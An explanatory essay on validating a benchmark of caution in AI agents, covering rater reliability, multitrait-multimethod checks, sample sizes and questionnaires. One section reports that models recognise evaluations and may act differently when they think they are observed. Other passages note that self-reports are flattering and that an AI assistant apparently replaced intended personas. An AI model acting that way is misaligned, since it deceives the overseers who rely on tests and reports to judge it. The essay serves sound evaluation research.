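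People should also rate a sample of the runs for caution, without knowing which model produced them or how it described itself. In Contreras's study, the guardedness ratings had a reliability of .62, with a median of 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability to .80 would take about 90 ratings per model, or 7,650 for 85 models. Contreras paid $2.50 for a session of about six ratings, so at the same rate these would cost about $3,200. Agents' runs take longer to read than chatbot replies, so the real cost would be higher.

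An LLM judge is cheaper, but the researchers should first check it against these ratings, especially for a bias towards long answers. In the same study, LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the number of words in a reply, while people's ratings correlated at .44.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, introduced a way to detect this kind of bias. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect scores. If two traits correlate strongly when the same people rate both, the traits may be related, or the raters may give high marks to whatever they like. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods.

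For the caution benchmark, the second trait could be verbosity. These correlations across models are invented:

| | Caution, counts | Verbosity, counts | Caution, raters | Verbosity, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, counts | (.81) | | | |
| Verbosity, counts | .15 | (.95) | | |
| Caution, raters | **.50** | .20 | (.80) | |
| Verbosity, raters | .10 | **.60** | .30 | (.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske require the bold correlations to be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (.20 and .10) and between different traits measured by the same method (.15 and .30). This example meets all three conditions. A fourth condition, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever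 methods the researcher uses, is informative only with three or more traits.

Suppose the raters' scores for caution and verbosity correlated at .70 instead of .30, and the two measures of caution at .20 instead of .50. The benchmark would fail, because the raters would apparently be rating wordier models as more cautious.

Tests of people often fail validation too. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only .13. The word-association test's low reliability (.28) doesn't fully explain this, because the courtesy ratings had a reliability of .82 and the two measures could therefore have correlated at up to √(.82 × .28), or .48.

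They also describe a study that compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings. The two sources agreed more closely about the same quality than about different ones for only one of 11 qualities, and even then the correlation was only .29. Self-descriptions that don't match what observers see are therefore an old problem in psychology.

Two methods can also be too similar for their agreement to be good evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, with agreement between nearly identical methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. When two LLM judges agree after reading the same transcript, this is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between a person's rating and a count of backup commands is better evidence of validity.

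### Stability and differences between models

The caution score should also pass A-B-D's three filters, for stability within a task, consistency across tasks and differences between models. In the example with variances of 3, 5 and 16, general differences between models make up 3/24, or 12.5%, of the variation between runs, just above the filter's minimum of 10%.

A task can fail this last filter because every model behaves well. If every model backs up the customer database in at least 98% of high-stakes runs, the task can't rank them, but it is still useful as a safety check. Benchmark designers could publish a pass mark for it and leave it out of the trait score.

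### Predicting behaviour in unseen tasks

Passing these tests would show that the ten tasks measure something consistently. To show that the result applies to other tasks, a separate team should write five more, and the researchers should publish their predictions before any model attempts the new tasks. For example, an agent might be about to email a client list to an address it hasn't checked, or it might have to merge code while a test is still running.

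If the five unseen tasks measure the same trait and also correlate at .30 with one another, their average has a reliability of .68. The ten-task score has a reliability of .81, so by the attenuation formula it should correlate with that average at √(.81 × .68), or .74. It should correlate with a single unseen task at √(.81 × .30), or .49. A correlation of .20 with the five-task average would therefore be a poor result, even if it were statistically significant and similar to results in human psychology.

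A dozen independent models would usually be enough to detect a correlation of .74. Weaker links, such as those between a questionnaire and behaviour, require many more. Researchers need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30, and about 194 for one of .20. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62, which is compatible with no relationship or with a strong one. With 85 models, the interval narrows to between .09 and .48.

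These numbers hold only if the models are independent, but models from one company often share training data and methods. Suppose the 85 models come from families of four, and models in the same family correlate at .70 on both the caution score and the unseen tasks. The study would then be about as precise as one with 85 / (1 + 3 × .70²) ≈ 34 independent models, and an observed correlation of .30 would no longer be significant.

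Contreras checked for this by leaving out each developer's models in turn, and no correlation of .20 or more changed sign. Such a check can show that one developer's models aren't responsible for the result, but neither the check nor running each model more often recovers the lost precision. Lin warns against counting repeated answers from one model as answers from different participants, and advises treating results from fewer than five models as describing only those models.

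### Adding to what people already know

A caution score could predict unseen behaviour without measuring caution, because more capable models may notice more risks and models that write more may ask more questions. A-B-D also found a link with capability, as models that scored higher on its "responsible" factor, which mostly measures polite and collaborative wording, completed fewer tasks (a correlation of −.31).

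The researchers should therefore predict behaviour in the unseen tasks from general capability and average reply length, then see how much adding the caution score improves the prediction. Leaving reply length aside for simplicity, suppose capability correlates at .45 with behaviour in the unseen tasks, the caution score correlates at .50 with it, and the two predictors correlate at .70 with each other. Capability alone explains .45², or 20%, of the variance in behaviour, and adding the caution score raises this to 27%. The caution score would explain 25% on its own, but most of that overlaps with what capability already explains.

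A benchmark should predict a new model's behaviour better than the assumption that the model will behave like the previous version. Otherwise, a developer could skip the tests and look up the older model's results. The improvement must also hold for model families that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction.

### Changing the trait

As a final test, researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model on runs in which an agent copies files before deleting them, then test it on payments, bookings and medical questions. If the model also starts to confirm bank details more often when the stakes are high, the same tendency probably underlies how it handles files and payments. If only its treatment of files changes, the training has produced a narrower habit. If it starts to confirm everything, including details the user has already confirmed, it has become more thorough but not more cautious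 under this definition.

A persona prompt is an alternative that requires fewer resources, but it needs the same controls as any persona study. The prompt could describe a character who dislikes losing things and plans for bad luck, and leave the model to infer what that character would do with an unfamiliar invoice.

Brennan and Cheong show how easily such a test can wrongly count a change in wording as a change in behaviour. They gave one model a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one, and asked each for advice about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. The replies sounded different, but both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same wording for it. Only the sceptical character's additional advice, to keep evidence before going to a manager, would count as a difference in caution.

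If neither training nor a persona changes behaviour in the unseen tasks, the score could still rank models correctly. People's traits can predict their behaviour even when nobody knows how to change those traits. But a developer couldn't assume that making a model more careful in the benchmark would make it more careful elsewhere.

### Whether models recognise the test

All of this could still fail to predict ordinary use if models behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models' AUROC scores were between .76 and .89. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would produce .50. The newest model in each company's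 family did best.

This shows what models can do when asked. During a task, they may not consider whether they are being tested or act on the answer. Some of the cues were also unrelated to testing. Models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model had written a real transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in their judgements.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above .70. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and such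 signs never exceeded .19. A reply that doesn't mention testing is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. However, the classifiers may have detected other differences between the prompts rather than awareness of testing, because the real prompts came from ordinary chats and the test prompts from benchmarks.

Developers can at least compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam did so about as often in safety evaluations as with real prompts, except in a test of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). This suggests the other evaluations weren't obviously artificial, though Beam may have recognised them without saying so.

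It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals related to test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that measured the "compliance gap", or how much a model's compliance depends on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five models had a gap of more than one percentage point. The paper also cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so results about harmful requests may not apply to backing up files.

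An effect that raised every model's score on the caution benchmark equally would not change the ranking. The bigger danger is that newer models recognise tests more often and so look more cautious than they are. To check, researchers could build a second version of each task from real files, system prompts and tools, then ask each model in a new conversation whether the original run looked like a test. The benchmark has failed if the models that recognise the original tasks most reliably also show the largest drop in caution on the realistic versions.

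Records of real use, with users' permission, would be better still. Researchers could also use them to measure, for example, how often users have to restore something an agent deleted, as a counterpart to the life outcomes that psychologists study.

### Updates and system prompts

A profile can go out of date without any visible change to the product. Lin cites research showing that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and recommends recording the exact version and date of every test. Repeating all ten tasks for one model takes 160 runs, 80 of them at high stakes. If the model takes a protective step in about half of the high-stakes runs, the difference between two tests has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a routine repeat would detect only large changes in caution.

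System prompts can also change the result. If a company tells its agent to work quickly and avoid unnecessary questions, the agent may stop confirming bank details, even if the same model reliably confirmed them in the benchmark. The company should therefore repeat the tests with its own prompt and tools.

A benchmark should also check that the prompt being tested is the intended one. Brennan and Cheong describe a research assistant with six personas, each meant to search an archive in a different way. After the system moved to new development software, three new personas, apparently written by the software's AI assistant, had replaced three of the originals. A test of the original personas would not have described the version that people were about to use.

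### A research workflow and an assurance proposal

Lin's workflow, first released as a preprint in 2025, and Brennan and Cheong's proposal of November 2026 cover different parts of this design. The workflow has six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits, and requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. Someone who uses a language model to sort survey answers mainly needs to show that it sorts them accurately. Someone who claims that models differ in caution also needs evidence of reliability, of the test's internal structure, and of its relations with other measures. They may also need to establish measurement invariance across models before interpreting a difference between two models as a difference in caution.

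The workflow is most useful for its advice on statistics and on planning the analysis in advance, but it leaves the choice of tasks to the researcher. It calls for scores to predict relevant behaviour, and its example is a neuroticism score that predicts negative words in generated text. However, that example comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who had used prompts to set the model's level of neuroticism.

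Brennan and Cheong start from a particular agent and ask whether it behaves as its developer intended. They test whether agents with different descriptions behave differently, whether each agent keeps its character across situations, and whether it drifts over time. Their test has 15 prompts in six settings, such as emotional support and ethical judgement. They describe each agent on five seven-point scales. The scale closest to caution is safety versus efficiency.

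Brennan and Cheong's evidence so far is preliminary. They ran each prompt once per character, all in one conversation, so they couldn't separate a character's habits from chance or from the effect of earlier prompts. The characters also noticed the test. The sceptical one asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework" and grew more suspicious as the conversation went on. A persona may affect how readily a model mentions being tested, but a single conversation can't establish this. Brennan and Cheong say that later runs use a new conversation for every prompt and repeat each one several times.

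A company could use Lin's workflow to test whether a caution score means anything, and Brennan and Cheong's checks to test whether an agent still behaves as intended after a new prompt or update. It would still have to work out how many tasks it needs, which depends on how strongly the tasks correlate.

### When a questionnaire can serve as a screen

A self-report questionnaire costs very little compared with 13,600 agent runs, so it is tempting to use one to decide which models to test. Whether this helps depends on how well it predicts behaviour. If two normally distributed scores correlate at *r*, the chance that a model in the top half on one is also in the top half on the other is:

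1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The chance is 53%, hardly better than a coin toss, at a correlation of .09, the average that Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings. It rises to 60% at .30 and to 77% at .74, the correlation expected from a successful ten-task benchmark.

A questionnaire with a confirmed correlation of .30 with behaviour could therefore help a developer choose 20 of 200 experimental versions for further testing. The developer would wrongly reject some good versions, but that matters little if there are many others and the developer runs the behavioural tests on every version it keeps. The correlation must have been measured on similar models and the same kind of behaviour, because a questionnaire that predicts verbosity may not predict caution.

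Self-reports may also reveal a strong tendency that fine-tuning has produced, but they don't make it safe to skip testing. A developer has good reason to look more closely if a model reports that it deletes files without checking, but still needs to run the test if the model denies it, because models' self-reports tend to be flattering.
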